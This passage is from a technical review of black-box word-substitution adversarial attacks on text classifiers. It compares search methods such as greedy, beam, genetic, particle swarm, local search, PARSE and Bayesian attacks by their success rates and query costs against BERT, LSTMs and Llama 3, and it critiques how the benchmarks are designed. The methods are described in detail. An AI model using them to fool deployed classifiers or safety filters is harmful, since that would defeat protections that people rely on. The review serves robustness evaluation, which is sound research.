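| WIR (UNK) to greedy | 6.3 | 623 | 99 |
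| Greedy to beam, width 8 | 3.2 | 4,736 | 1,480 |
| Beam, width 8, to PSO | 4.5 | 14,733 | 3,274 |

Going from UNK to PWWS gains 2.1 points for 72 extra queries, or about 34 per point, the fewest of any step. Doubling the beam width from 4 to 8 takes about 3,840 extra queries per point, while going from a width of 4 to PSO takes about 3,350. An evaluator whose query budget allows more than a width of 4 on these reviews might as well use PSO.

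These ratios are only a rough guide, because the averages cover different texts: 332 successes in 1,000 inputs for UNK and 472 for PSO. Multiplying each average by its number of successes gives the total queries that all the successful attacks used:

| Method | Successes | Queries on all successes | Queries per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIR (UNK) | 332 | about 62,000 | |
| Greedy | 395 | about 320,000 | about 4,100 |
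| Beam, width 8 | 427 | about 2.4 million | about 64,000 |
| PSO | 472 | about 9.6 million | about 160,000 |

At 10 milliseconds per query, UNK's successful attacks would take about 10 minutes and PSO's about 27 hours. These totals exclude failed attacks, of which UNK had 668 and PSO had 528. Including them would almost certainly widen the gap, since a failed PSO attack normally runs all 20 iterations.

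Text length accounts for much of the query count. The average Yelp review is 7.6 times as long as the average MR sentence. Against BERT with GloVe candidates, UNK used 6.7 times as many queries per success on Yelp as on MR, greedy search 23 times as many, and beam search with width 8 about 32 times as many. Yoo and colleagues plotted queries against input length and found roughly linear growth for WIR and quadratic growth for greedy and beam search.

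Attacks on short texts need few enough queries that the tradeoff hardly matters to someone testing their own model. Beam search with width 8 never averaged more than 632 queries per success on MR, or more than 125 on SNLI.

### Success under a query budget

Yoo and colleagues also calculated how many inputs each algorithm successfully attacked within a given number of queries. On Yelp and MR, WIR did relatively well after a few queries, so an attacker with a small query budget would choose it. Greedy and beam search overtook WIR at larger budgets, and the genetic algorithm and PSO lagged behind.

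SNLI was the exception, because ranking the words took more queries than it saved. Against BERT with GloVe candidates, UNK averaged 22 queries per successful attack. The gradient ordering, which needs no ranking queries, averaged 5, so most of UNK's queries went to ranking. Full greedy search averaged 7, so it had usually finished before UNK tried its first replacement.

The same overhead affects WIR at very small budgets on every data set. On a review of 152 words, for example, UNK and DEL can't succeed within 100 queries. The gradient and random orderings start replacing words at once, so they were ahead at the smallest budgets, but UNK and DEL beat random order at all larger ones.

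PSO needs a very large query budget to gain its advantage on long reviews. Its successful attacks against BERT on Yelp used an average of 20,279 to 62,346 queries, depending on the search space, while the curves for Yelp stop at 20,000. An evaluator who capped queries at a few thousand would see little or no sign of the high success rates that PSO reached without a cap.

### Random order, PWWS and the genetic algorithm

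Random order is an ablation that removes the ranking to measure how much the ranking contributes. UNK had a higher success rate than random order in all 15 scenarios, but its lead averaged only 1.4 points with GloVe or WordNet candidates, compared with 9.4 with HowNet candidates. This fits the idea that unhelpful replacements use up the similarity allowance, since HowNet offers candidates for more words and so gives random order more chances to make unhelpful replacements.

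UNK's success rate was at least as high as the gradient ordering's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, even though the gradient ordering uses the victim model's internals. An attacker without access to the gradients therefore loses little. The gradient ordering did especially badly with HowNet candidates. Against BERT on SNLI, it reached 68.4%, compared with 82.6% for random order. The paper doesn't explain why an informed ordering would do worse than a random one.

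Yoo and colleagues question whether PWWS is useful. It beat UNK in every scenario, but greedy search beat it in 12 of the 15 and used fewer queries than it did in 8. They report an average advantage of 2.5% for greedy search, which seems to be a relative figure because the difference is about 1.5 percentage points.

Their conclusion fits short texts better than long ones. The 8 scenarios in which PWWS used more queries than greedy search are all on MR or SNLI. On Yelp, PWWS used 27% to 46% as many queries per success as greedy search, and its success rate was usually 1 to 5 points lower. Against BERT on Yelp with HowNet candidates, PWWS did better on both measures, with a success rate of 95.1% against 93.2% and 1,300 queries against 3,668. For long texts and a budget of several hundred queries, PWWS seems a sensible compromise between UNK and greedy search.

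The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search with width 8 in 11 of the 15 scenarios. It had a higher success rate in only one of the 15, against the LSTM on MR with GloVe candidates, where the difference was 0.4 percentage points, or two texts. Yoo and colleagues therefore call it generally strictly worse than beam search.

The genetic algorithm beat greedy search in all nine scenarios with short texts, by 0.2 to 6.2 points, but used 5 to 15 times as many queries. On Yelp, where the reviews are long, it lost to greedy search in five of the six scenarios and still used more queries. It probably did poorly on long reviews because it chooses which words to mutate at random.

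The genetic algorithm also beat WIR with TextFooler's DEL ordering in 14 of the 15 scenarios. This agrees with what Morris and colleagues found under equal constraints.

### What the benchmark recommends

For texts of a sentence or two, Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search, which had a high success rate without being too slow. For texts longer than a few sentences, or when time is short, they recommend WIR. For long texts where only the success rate matters, they recommend beam search or PSO.

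The results support the advice on short texts well. Beam search with width 8 matched PSO there with a fraction of the queries and changed the fewest words. On long texts, the advice goes straight from WIR to beam search and PSO, but full greedy search is a reasonable middle option. Against BERT on Yelp with GloVe candidates, full greedy search scored 6.3 points higher than UNK and used less than a third as many queries as even the narrower beam search.

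None of this advice applies to a library's complete, ready-made attacks. TextAttack's *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, a documentation page based on the paper, advises against comparing the library's attack recipes directly because they use different constraints and thresholds.

### How far the results extend

The benchmark covers English text and two victim models that were already familiar in 2020, BERT and an LSTM. The choice of victim model affected the results. On MR and Yelp, PSO's lead over greedy search averaged 5.6 points against BERT and 1.9 against the LSTM. The LSTM was easier to fool, so greedy search left fewer failures for PSO to turn into successes. The algorithms might differ more against a model more robust than BERT, or such a model might have so few adversarial examples in a strict search space that all the algorithms fail at similar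 rates.

Small gaps also call for caution, because a single text accounts for 0.2 points on MR and 0.1 on the other data sets. Yoo and colleagues also do not report how much results vary over repeated runs for the genetic algorithm, PSO or random order. A half-point gap between PSO and beam search could easily reverse with a different random seed.

Both population-based algorithms used the settings from their original papers, which may suit neither a short SNLI hypothesis nor a long review. They were also limited to 20 iterations, so "unlimited queries" is not quite accurate for them.

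Zang and colleagues varied the population size and the number of iterations, and PSO stayed ahead of the genetic algorithm throughout, especially with few iterations or a small population. But they compared the algorithms at equal numbers of iterations. In TextAttack's version, one iteration of PSO can take about ten times as many queries as one generation of the genetic algorithm, so the result doesn't show which is better for a given number of queries.

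Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, later tested attacks on newer models. They kept WordNet replacement fixed and compared 12 ways of selecting the next word to replace. Their baseline removes each word in turn, much like DEL. Another method, BinarySelect, removes half of the text at a time and keeps the half whose removal hurts the prediction most, repeating this until one word is left. Their best method first looks for the most influential sentence in this way and then for the most influential words within it.

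On IMDB, all 12 versions succeeded on 70% or 71% of inputs against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, while the average number of queries per success ranged from 295 to 447. Against Llama 3, a large language model from 2024, success rates ranged from 97% to 100% and queries from 415 to 581. Word selection mostly changed how many queries these attacks needed. GPT-2 was an exception, with success rates between 69% and 99%.

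The savings over ordinary WIR were modest. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the sentence-based method cut the average number of queries by about 15%, from 425 to 362. The larger saving of up to 25.82% that Belde and colleagues report appears to use BinarySelect as the baseline. Against Llama 3, the sentence-based method used between 436 and 459 queries, slightly more than the baseline's 430.

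## Whether the benchmark tasks can separate good search from bad

When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on MR with GloVe candidates, beam search with width 8, the genetic algorithm and PSO each succeeded on 109 of 500 reviews. The algorithms may be equally good, or only about 109 reviews may have an adversarial example to find. In *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), Berger, Riezler, Ebert and Sokolov attribute the tie to the task. They tested search methods in the same setting and found that random choices did surprisingly well.

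### A gradient search and four simple baselines

Their own search, DiscreteZOO, borrows from zeroth-order optimization, which estimates a function's gradient from its values alone. For a continuous input x, the method moves x a small distance h in a direction u and computes

[f(x + hu) − f(x)] / h

This approximates the slope in direction u, and combining the slopes in several directions gives an estimate of the gradient. The attacker needs only the victim model's scores, so the approach suits the black-box setting.

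Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker estimates a gradient by swapping a word for a neighbour and using the difference between their vectors as a direction. Suppose a word has 50 candidates and the search scores two of them. One raises the score by 0.06 and the other lowers it by 0.04. The estimated gradient points towards the first and away from the second, so the search can favour untried candidates that lie in that direction. If the estimate is accurate enough, the search finds a strong replacement without scoring all 50.

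Berger and colleagues also tested four simple baselines:

- Random search replaces a word with a randomly chosen candidate.
- Closest search picks the candidate most similar to the original word.
- Farthest search picks the least similar candidate that the constraints allow.
- Random search with continued sampling draws further candidates instead of settling for the first.

Random, closest and farthest search need no queries to choose a replacement, only to check whether the label has flipped. These are the results against BERT on MR, with the thresholds for word and sentence similarity at 0.9:

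| Search | Success rate (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Random, continued sampling | 17.3 | 15.1 |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8 | 174.9 |

Continued sampling achieved 79% of beam search's success rate with less than a tenth of the queries. Its success rate was also within half a percentage point of that of WIR with the UNK ordering, which succeeded on 17.8% of inputs with 28 queries in the 2020 benchmark. DiscreteZOO did not improve results here.

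Without the constraints, nearly every method reached a 100% success rate. Continued sampling reached 98.7% with 15.9 queries, but it changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 9.2% for greedy search. The share of words changed therefore separated these two methods much better than the success rate did. Berger and colleagues found that gradient estimates helped slightly in this larger search space.

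### Most words have no neighbour

Berger and colleagues attribute the results to how few replacements the constraints allow. At a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, words have an average of only 0.72 neighbours. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of words have any (0.72 / 2.63).

This leaves a gradient estimate with almost nothing to predict, since fewer than one candidate per word remains on average after the search has scored two. The baselines also become hard to tell apart, because random, closest and farthest search all make the same choice when a word has one candidate.

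The neighbour counts give a rough size for the whole search space. In a 20-word review, about 5.5 words have candidates, with an average of 2.63 each. This allows about 14 one-word changes and, when changes are combined, about (2.63 + 1)^5.5 ≈ 1,200 texts. An 8-word SNLI hypothesis has about 2.2 replaceable words and only 16 changed versions.

These estimates assume that the words in a review have a typical number of neighbours, and they ignore the other constraints. As a check, the table compares the average query counts published in the 2020 benchmark with the number of queries each search would need for three replacements in a space of this size.

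| Search | Estimated queries | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 35 | 35 |
| Beam, width 4 | 98 | 95 |
| Beam, width 8 | 182 | 175 |

The match is close, although some errors may cancel out. The part-of-speech and sentence-similarity constraints remove candidates, while the reviews on which an attack succeeds probably have more candidates than average.

In such a small space, the elaborate searches mostly repeat queries they have already made. In Yoo and colleagues' results, PSO averaged 2,413 queries per success on MR, about twice the number of variants of a typical review, and 1,248 on SNLI, nearly 80 times the number of variants of a typical hypothesis.

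### Loosening the constraints

If a small search space hides the differences between algorithms, a larger one should reveal them. An appendix to *Don't Search for a Search Method* gives results for MR with the thresholds lowered from 0.9 to 0.7. The table shows success rates in percent, and the 0.9 figure for WIR comes from the 2020 benchmark.

| Thresholds | Random | WIR (UNK) | Beam, width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
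| 0.9 | 11.5 | 17.8 | 21.8 |
| 0.7 | 33.6 | 78.2 | 90.2 |

Beam search's lead over random search grew from 10.3 to 56.6 points, and its lead over WIR from 4 to 12. Removing all the constraints then closed most of the gaps, because almost any search could flip almost any label. The success rate therefore separates the algorithms best under intermediate constraints, when adversarial examples exist for most inputs but are still hard to find.

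Measuring the gaps in percentage points exaggerates part of this change. WIR's success rate was 82% of beam search's at 0.9 and 87% at 0.7, so it did slightly better relative to beam search in the larger space. Its deficit looked small at 0.9 mainly because few inputs had an adversarial example. Random search, however, fell from 53% to 37% of beam search's rate, so choosing replacements well did matter more in the larger space.

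Lower thresholds also admit texts whose meaning has changed, so many of the additional successes at 0.7 may not be genuine adversarial examples. This makes lower thresholds unsuitable for measuring robustness, but they are still acceptable for comparing algorithms purely as search procedures, since the victim model's scores define a search problem whether or not the texts are valid.

Berger and colleagues conclude that TextAttack's benchmark tasks are too easy and their constraints too strict for meaningful research on black-box attacks. This conclusion is convincing for MR and SNLI with GloVe candidates, but too broad for the whole benchmark. Some gaps between search algorithms exceeded ten points with HowNet candidates and on the long Yelp reviews.

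Even with sparse neighbours, there can be large gaps between search algorithms on Yelp. If 27% of the words in a 152-word review have candidates, about 42 words are replaceable and the search space contains roughly 10^23 texts. A strict threshold makes the search trivial only when the text is also short.

A weak victim model can also hide differences between algorithms, because they all succeed against it. This could explain the unconstrained results but not the strict ones, where beam search failed on 78% of inputs. A newer victim model may not be harder to attack either, since nearly every attack on Llama 3 succeeded in Belde and colleagues' tests.

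When every method succeeds on a task, an evaluator can make the task harder by using a victim model trained to resist substitutions or by limiting how many words an attack may change. TextAttack added a constraint on the number of modified words in version 0.3.5, according to its change log (QData, *Releases*). In a 20-word review, a limit of three words would rule out most of the successes that continued sampling found without a limit, which changed more than seven words on average, but would keep most of greedy search's.

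### Trying every text as a yardstick

An evaluator cannot tell from a 21.8% success rate whether the search missed anything without knowing how many inputs have an adversarial example in the search space. On short texts with few candidates, the evaluator can count these inputs by trying every valid text. Dividing an algorithm's successes by that count gives its recall, the share of attackable inputs for which it found an adversarial example.

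Neither the 2020 benchmark nor the 2021 paper reports how many inputs exhaustive search could attack successfully. Beam search succeeded on 109 of the 500 MR reviews and greedy search on 103. If exhaustive search would also succeed on 109, beam search has perfect recall and greedy search has 94%. If it would succeed on 150, their recall is 73% and 69%, and a better algorithm could succeed on up to 41 more reviews than beam search. The published success rates are compatible with both cases.

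The strict SNLI space would be easy to enumerate. At about 16 texts per hypothesis, 1,000 inputs need around 16,000 queries, which would take about 16 seconds at a thousand texts a second. A few hypotheses with many candidates would raise the total, but enumeration would still be fast.

MR needs a cutoff because the number of variants grows quickly with review length. A review with 7 replaceable words has about 8,300 variants, while one with 11 has about 1.4 million. An evaluator could enumerate every review with up to 10,000 variants and compare the algorithms' recall on those. The remaining reviews are longer and probably harder to search, so the evaluator shouldn't generalize from recall on the shorter ones to the whole data set.

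Exhaustive search can also find examples that step-by-step search can't reach. For instance, changing a singular noun and its verb to the plural may produce a grammatical sentence when changing only one of them doesn't. If a grammar constraint rejects both intermediate texts, greedy and beam search can't reach the final one. An evaluator should count such cases separately because the failure comes from changing one word at a time, and a wider beam would not fix it.

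An evaluator cannot enumerate 10^23 versions of a Yelp review but can test every one- and two-word change. With the same neighbour counts, a 152-word review has about 6,000 such changes, fewer than a third of the 20,279 queries that PSO averaged per success. Testing them all would show how often greedy search missed a successful pair of replacements. For inputs that need more changes, the evaluator can pool those that any algorithm attacked successfully in any run. The pool gives a lower bound on the number of attackable inputs, so recall measured against it may be too high.

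### Two results for the same genetic algorithm

The 2020 and 2021 papers both report results for a genetic algorithm attacking BERT on MR with GloVe candidates. Their beam search results agree almost exactly, but their genetic algorithm results do not.

| Search | 2020 success | 2020 queries | 2021 success | 2021 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 21.8% | 174.9 |
| Genetic | 21.8% | 516 | 19.4% | 2,659 |

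The genetic algorithm's two results differ by 12 successfully attacked texts, twice the gap between greedy search and beam search with width 8 in the 2020 benchmark. This is enough to change the ranking. Greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of inputs in 2020, and the genetic algorithm beats that only with its earlier result.

The discrepancy is unlikely to come from a different victim model, set of inputs or threshold, or from averaging queries over failures. Any of these would almost certainly have changed the beam search results too, and those agree. The version of the 2020 paper doesn't explain it either, because the published versions give the same figures.

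Random variation can't plausibly explain the gap in success. If input i succeeds with probability p_i in any one run, the variance of the total number of successes is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i). Inputs that always succeed or always fail add nothing to this variance, and an input that succeeds half the time adds 0.25. For a gap of 12 between two runs to equal two standard deviations, about 72 inputs would have to succeed half the time. If only 109 inputs were attackable, the algorithm would average about 73 successes, far below the 97 and 109 in the two papers.

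A software bug is a better candidate explanation for the query counts. According to QData's release notes, TextAttack version 0.2.15 fixed a bug that made the library report too few queries on average. StatNLP's *DiscreteZoo*, the code for the 2021 paper, is a fork (a modified copy) of both TextAttack and the 2020 benchmark's code. The Ecosyste.ms index entry for the benchmark's code, *textattack-search-benchmark*, dates its last update to 11 October 2020. The fix may therefore have come between the two experiments, but the release notes don't list which searches the bug affected.

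The bug could have affected the genetic algorithm but not beam search if TextAttack reported the query count stored with the successful text. That count would omit the queries in the rest of the genetic algorithm's generation, while beam search makes no queries after its successful pass. But this would explain fewer than 1,000 of the 2,143 queries in the gap, because one generation in this space takes fewer than 1,000 queries even if every mutation tries every word.

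Caching doesn't explain the gap either. Counting repeated texts in 2021 but not in 2020 would have sharply raised the genetic algorithm's count. But the 2020 counts evidently included repeats too, since PSO could hardly have found 1,248 different texts in a typical SNLI search space.

A difference in the mutation step could account for most of the extra queries. With 14 one-word changes available, two generations would take about 590 queries if each mutation tried only one word, as in Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode. They would take up to about 2,200 if each mutation could go on to try other words, as in TextAttack's later code. These figures are fairly close to the two published averages, but it is a guess that the experiments differed in this way.

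The defaults that TextAttack lists for this algorithm match those of the 2020 benchmark, and no documented change explains both the higher query count and the lower success rate. Until someone reruns both versions of the code on the same inputs, a difference of two or three points involving this genetic algorithm is too uncertain to support a ranking. Anyone who publishes a new comparison should give the exact software version and settings, and rerun the baselines instead of copying them from an older table.

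### Signs of an uninformative task

The easiest way to spot a task that can't separate good search from bad is to run a strong random baseline, with the same query budget and limit on changed words as the other algorithms. If random search comes close to the best method, the task offers little reward for careful search. Plain random search on strict MR averaged only 5.4 queries, so its 11.5% success rate understates what an attacker could achieve by chance with a few more draws.

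Zero variance across random seeds suggests that a randomized search algorithm has found all the successes it can. If PSO succeeds on the same inputs in five runs, every input is probably either easy for PSO or out of its reach. The evaluator needs to compare which inputs succeeded in each run, because two runs can both succeed on 109 texts without succeeding on the same ones. Some variation between runs is a good sign. If 20 of 500 inputs each had a 50% chance of success, the success rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points.

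When all methods finish near the same success rate, the evaluator can use that rate to decide what to change. If it is near 100%, the evaluator needs a more robust victim model, tighter constraints or a smaller budget. If it is low, such as 20%, the evaluator can check whether any attackable inputs remain by enumeration or by pooling successes. If none remain, longer texts or more candidates per word would make the comparison more informative, provided the candidates still preserve the meaning.

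A large test set can also contain very few informative inputs. On strict MR, greedy search and beam search with width 8 differed by a net six successes out of 500. If beam search succeeded on six inputs where greedy search failed, and the reverse never happened, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.03. If the split was eight to two, the net difference would still be six, but the p-value would be 0.11. Publishing the wins and losses for each pair of algorithms lets readers see how many inputs decided the comparison.

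## Newer search methods compared in the same search spaces

Greedy search can't undo a bad replacement, and word importance ranking (WIR) usually queries the victim model for each word before changing any of them. Most of the search methods below are designed to fix one of these weaknesses. They were usually tested in the search space of an older attack, so the results mostly show the effect of the search alone.

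### Local search

Liu and colleagues build up a set of replacements, as greedy search does, but also let the search revise it. Each step considers three kinds of change:

- Insertion replaces one more word of the original text.
- Deletion restores an original word.
- Exchange swaps a replacement for another candidate.

Local search scores every text that is one allowed change away from the current text, moves to the best one and repeats. It stops when the label flips or no change raises the score.

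In the earlier invented example, greedy search makes replacements A, B and C and gets stuck at 0.45. Local search can make the same three, then delete A and reach 0.62, which flips the label.

Revising adds few queries. In the 10-word text with 5 candidates per word, a word that the search has already replaced still offers five changes: its four other candidates and the original word. Each step therefore scores 50 texts, and three steps take 150 queries, compared with 135 for greedy search. A cache cuts the 150 to 139, because most revisions lead back to texts that the search has already scored. (The published pseudocode also lets an exchange drop a replacement at one position and add one at another, which would take more queries.)

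In each exchange, local search picks a substitute from the original word's candidates, not from those of the current substitute, so it stays in the same search space as greedy search.

Liu and colleagues replaced only the search algorithm in each of five published attacks. They attacked texts of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, followed by the average number of queries.

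| Victim and data | Original search | Result | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | PSO | 89.4 / 1,642 | 89.6 / 344 |
| BERT, SNLI | PSO | 76.4 / 2,151 | 76.4 / 233 |
| BERT, IMDB | PSO | 94.8 / 5,375 | 94.2 / 4,332 |
| LSTM, IMDB | Genetic | 94.6 / 2,257 | 99.3 / 665 |
| BERT, MR | TextFooler | 78.6 / 128 | 92.9 / 614 |
| Word-CNN, IMDB | PWWS | 82.8 / 153 | 85.6 / 599 |

Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of 26 scenarios, which also included question answering and translation. Its lead over particle swarm optimization (PSO) was never more than 1.9 points, so its main advantage over PSO was using fewer queries. In Liu and colleagues' results, local search cut queries by at least ten times in only two of the eight comparisons with population-based search, although they describe the reduction as an order of magnitude in six. On IMDB with BERT, the reduction was 19%.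 Local search still needs many queries on long texts because each step scores every possible one-word change.

Local search has a larger lead, 14 points, over TextFooler's search, but much of it could come from rescanning the text after each replacement, since TextFooler's search replaces words in a fixed order. In the 2020 benchmark, full greedy search, which also rescans, beat the same kind of fixed ordering by 25 points against BERT on MR with HowNet candidates. Liu and colleagues also tested insertion alone, which is plain greedy search. Its success rate was consistently lower than that of the full local search, so the ability to undo a replacement evidently helps too.

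### What the guarantee is worth

Liu and colleagues also derive a lower bound for local search. If the score is submodular (replacements never reinforce one another) and some word has more than two candidates, local search reaches at least half of the best possible score in the search space. An older bound for greedy search, on submodular scores that can fall as well as rise, gets weaker as texts get longer. With 20 replaceable words, it guarantees at most a twentieth of the best score.

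Reaching half of the best score doesn't guarantee a successful attack, though. The score never exceeds 1, so half of the best score is at most 0.5, and with two classes the label flips only when the score is above 0.5.

The bound weakens further when the score is not submodular. In slightly simplified form, it becomes

2 f(S) ≥ f(C) + ξλ

Here f(S) is the score that local search reaches and f(C) is the best possible score. The submodularity index λ is zero for a submodular score and negative otherwise. It measures the largest amount by which the gain from two replacements together exceeds the sum of their separate gains. The factor ξ grows with the number of candidates and replacements.

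In the 10-word text with 50 candidates, suppose that S and C each contain three replacements and share none. Then ξ is 138. If the best score is 0.95 and λ is −0.001, local search must reach at least 0.41. If λ is −0.01, the lower bound is negative and gives no guarantee. This can happen because of a single pair of replacements whose combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects by one percentage point.

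Liu and colleagues checked 100 texts each from AG's News, SST-2 and IMDB for submodularity. Only one of the 300, a film review from SST-2, had a submodular score. One violation anywhere in the search space disqualifies a text, so this result shows that nearly all texts have violations but gives little indication of their size, which determines how much of the guarantee still holds.

Liu and colleagues also compared local search with the true optimum on one 27-word SST-2 review, whose search space was small enough for them to score every text in it. Local search came close to the optimum, and the calculated lower bound was close to 0.5. They take this to mean that local search will "almost surely" succeed, but an attack that scores just below 0.5 still fails. The near-optimal result is more encouraging than the bound, but it comes from a single review. Repeating the comparison on a few hundred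 reviews with similarly small search spaces would show how often local search misses an adversarial example.

### PARSE and unstable rankings

In *PARSE*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) first observe that word rankings are fragile. They rank the words of a text with the UNK ordering, delete the least important word and rank the rest again. They call a word unstable if a different word now holds its original rank. Averaged across three victim models, 45.5% of the words in MR reviews and 72.4% of the words in the longer Yelp reviews were unstable.

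Most of these words swap ranks with others of similar importance, so PARSE treats consecutive unstable ranks as one group. In "This is a wonderful movie full of grace and hope", "wonderful" and "full" have stable ranks, while "grace" and "hope" form a group even though they aren't adjacent in the sentence.

PARSE works through the words and groups in order of average rank. For a stable word, it picks the best candidate, as WIR does. For a group, it looks for the best combination, so two words with two candidates each give four combinations to score. It can also keep several of the best texts after each step, as beam search does.

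The unstable groups in Yelp reviews contain about ten words on average. With 5 candidates per word, a ten-word group has almost 10 million combinations, yet PARSE with a beam width of 1 averaged only 378 queries on one set of Yelp reviews. The implementation must therefore use a shortcut within large groups, and anyone who reimplements the method from its formula will need one too.

These are the results for 500 Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates, against TextCNN, a small convolutional network:

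| Search | Success rate (%) | Average queries | Hours for all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIR (UNK) | 91.8 | 221 | 0.4 |
| PARSE, width 1 | 93.2 | 378 | 0.4 |
| PARSE, width 8 | 96.8 | 1,065 | 1.6 |
| Greedy | 96.4 | 3,327 | 7.6 |
| Beam, width 8 | 97.8 | 18,327 | 58.7 |
| PSO | 98.5 | 51,341 | 111.8 |

PARSE with width 8 used about a third as many queries as greedy search and succeeded on about two more reviews. On the short MR reviews, it used 33% to 54% fewer queries than greedy search, but its success rate was 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points lower.

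Much of the improvement over WIR comes from the beam. Zhan and colleagues attacked an LSTM on MR using PARSE without the grouping, again with HowNet candidates. Widening the beam from 1 to 8 raised success from 72.5% to 77.2%, and adding the groups raised it to 80.4%. At width 1, the groups added only 1.8 points. They also require a second round of ranking queries.

### Why genetic search beat beam search in the PARSE results

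In Zhan and colleagues' results for MR, the genetic algorithm beat beam search with width 8 in all four combinations of victim model and candidates. In the 2020 benchmark, it did so in only one of 15 scenarios, by 0.4 points.

| Victim and candidates, MR | Beam, width 8 | Genetic | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, GloVe | 90.9 | 93.7 | 2.8 |
| LSTM, HowNet | 83.7 | 88.4 | 4.7 |
| TextCNN, GloVe | 93.5 | 95.3 | 1.9 |
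| TextCNN, HowNet | 81.3 | 88.4 | 7.0 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Each figure is an average over five runs, and 7 points on 500 reviews amount to 35 texts.

A larger search space might help the genetic algorithm by giving crossover more replacements to combine. Zhan and colleagues list no minimum similarity between a word and its GloVe replacement, whereas the 2020 benchmark required a cosine of 0.9. Greedy search against the LSTM succeeded on 89% of Zhan and colleagues' MR reviews, compared with 38% in the benchmark. But the genetic algorithm's lead was largest with HowNet candidates, for which both papers used similar constraints.

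Unequal constraint checks could explain the HowNet results. If Zhan and colleagues' genetic algorithm lacked the constraint check after crossover that the 2020 benchmark added, it could succeed with texts that beam search had to reject.

Their figures for text quality fit this explanation but don't prove that a check was missing. Against the LSTM with HowNet candidates, the genetic algorithm changed 11.2% of the words, and its texts had an average similarity of 0.880 to the originals. Beam search changed 8.5%, with a similarity of 0.909. But random-order replacement, which has no crossover, did about as badly as the genetic algorithm on both measures.

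So far, the PARSE results are weak evidence that genetic search finds valid examples that beam search misses. Running every successful text through the same constraint check would settle whether it does.

### Learning word relevance from past queries

Lee and colleagues' Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA) submits changed texts from the start, apart from a few queries to order its blocks. It learns from the results which positions matter, rather than ranking the words in a separate pass.

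To do this, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for an untried text from the results for similar ones and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. BBA defines the similarity of two texts x and x' as

k(x, x') = σ² × the product of exp(−1/β_i) over every position i where they differ

The constant σ² sets the overall scale, and each position has its own β_i. A difference at a position with a β of 10 multiplies the similarity by 0.90, while a β of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.14. If replacing "terrible" keeps causing large changes in the prediction, the fit gives that position a small β. The value 1/β_i thus measures the word's importance, and BBA updates it as results come in.

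BBA chooses its next queries from the texts that differ by one word from the best text so far. It favours those with the highest expected improvement, which is the average gain its model predicts over the current best, counting any loss as zero. It also varies the texts within each batch of queries. On AG's News with WordNet candidates, attacks on an LSTM succeeded on 83.2% of inputs using 86 queries with varied batches, compared with 74.3% using 127 queries when batches contained only the top-ranked texts.

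Lee and colleagues ran BBA in the search space of each attack they compared it with. These are the results for PSO's space, which uses HowNet candidates:

| Victim and data | PSO | BBA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 90.9 / 6,299 | 90.9 / 403 |
| XLNet-base, MR | 91.3 / 4,504 | 91.3 / 321 |
| LSTM, MR | 94.4 / 2,030 | 94.4 / 138 |
| BERT, Yelp | 98.8 / 86,611 | 98.8 / 283 |
| BERT, AG's News | 67.2 / 65,860 | 70.8 / 5,176 |

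Both methods had the same success rate in the first four rows. They had probably found an adversarial example for nearly every input that had one, so no search could have done much better. On AG's News, PSO failed on some inputs where BBA succeeded, despite using almost 13 times as many queries.

BBA succeeded more often than searches with fixed word orders. Against BERT on MR, its success rate was 95.7% versus 89.2% for TextFooler's search with embedding candidates, and 88.3% versus 82.0% for PWWS with WordNet candidates. PWWS averaged 143 queries and BBA averaged 94. Without the extra queries it uses to reduce the number of changed words, BBA averaged 25, slightly more than it takes to rank the words of a 20-word review by deletion.

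### Attention and hashing

Like WIR, the attack in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) goes through words in a fixed order, but it ranks them by multiplying two estimates of each word's importance.

The first estimate comes from a separate classifier whose attention mechanism weights each word by its influence on the classifier's output. One pass produces the weights for the whole text without querying the victim model.

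For the second, the method considers every valid replacement for a word but submits only a sample to the victim model. A sentence encoder turns each changed text into a vector, and locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) sorts similar vectors into the same bucket. LSH draws five random directions, records whether each vector points towards or away from each one, and groups vectors with the same five results. Two vectors 10 degrees apart have the same result for any one direction with probability 1 − 10/180, so they share a bucket about 75% of the time.

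The method repeats the draw 15 times and uses the draw that produces the fewest buckets. It submits one random text from each bucket and takes the largest drop in the victim model's confidence as the word's second estimate. If 50 changed texts fall into four buckets, it needs four queries instead of 50. Two texts can have similar encodings but get very different predictions from the victim model, so sampling can miss a strong candidate. This lowers the word's rank, but the attack can still find the candidate later because the replacement step tries every one.

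These are the results for Yelp reviews against BERT, with queries averaged over successful attacks:

| Search space | Original search | Attention and hashing |
|---|---|---|
| PSO | 93.2 / 73,307 | 91.6 / 554 |
| Genetic | 85.0 / 6,078 | 84.4 / 274 |
| PWWS | 93.8 / 1,014 | 92.6 / 366 |
| TextFooler | 94.6 / 810 | 93.2 / 546 |

The method's success rate was 0.6 to 1.6 points lower here, but it used fewer queries in every search space. Maheshwary and colleagues report at least 33% fewer queries than TextFooler, but on MultiNLI, a sentence-pair task like SNLI, the reduction was only 12% when attacking BERT. TextFooler already ranks each word with a single query, which leaves fewer queries for hashing to eliminate.

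Removing either estimate lowered the attack's success rate and increased the number of queries. On IMDB with PWWS's candidates, the full method succeeded on 96.4% of inputs with 563 queries, hashing alone on 95.3% with 695, and attention alone on 94.0% with 851. Random order used only 508 queries but succeeded on just 90.5% of inputs. Oddly, attention alone needed more queries than random order, though neither uses queries to rank words. Perhaps the words with the most attention also have the most synonyms.

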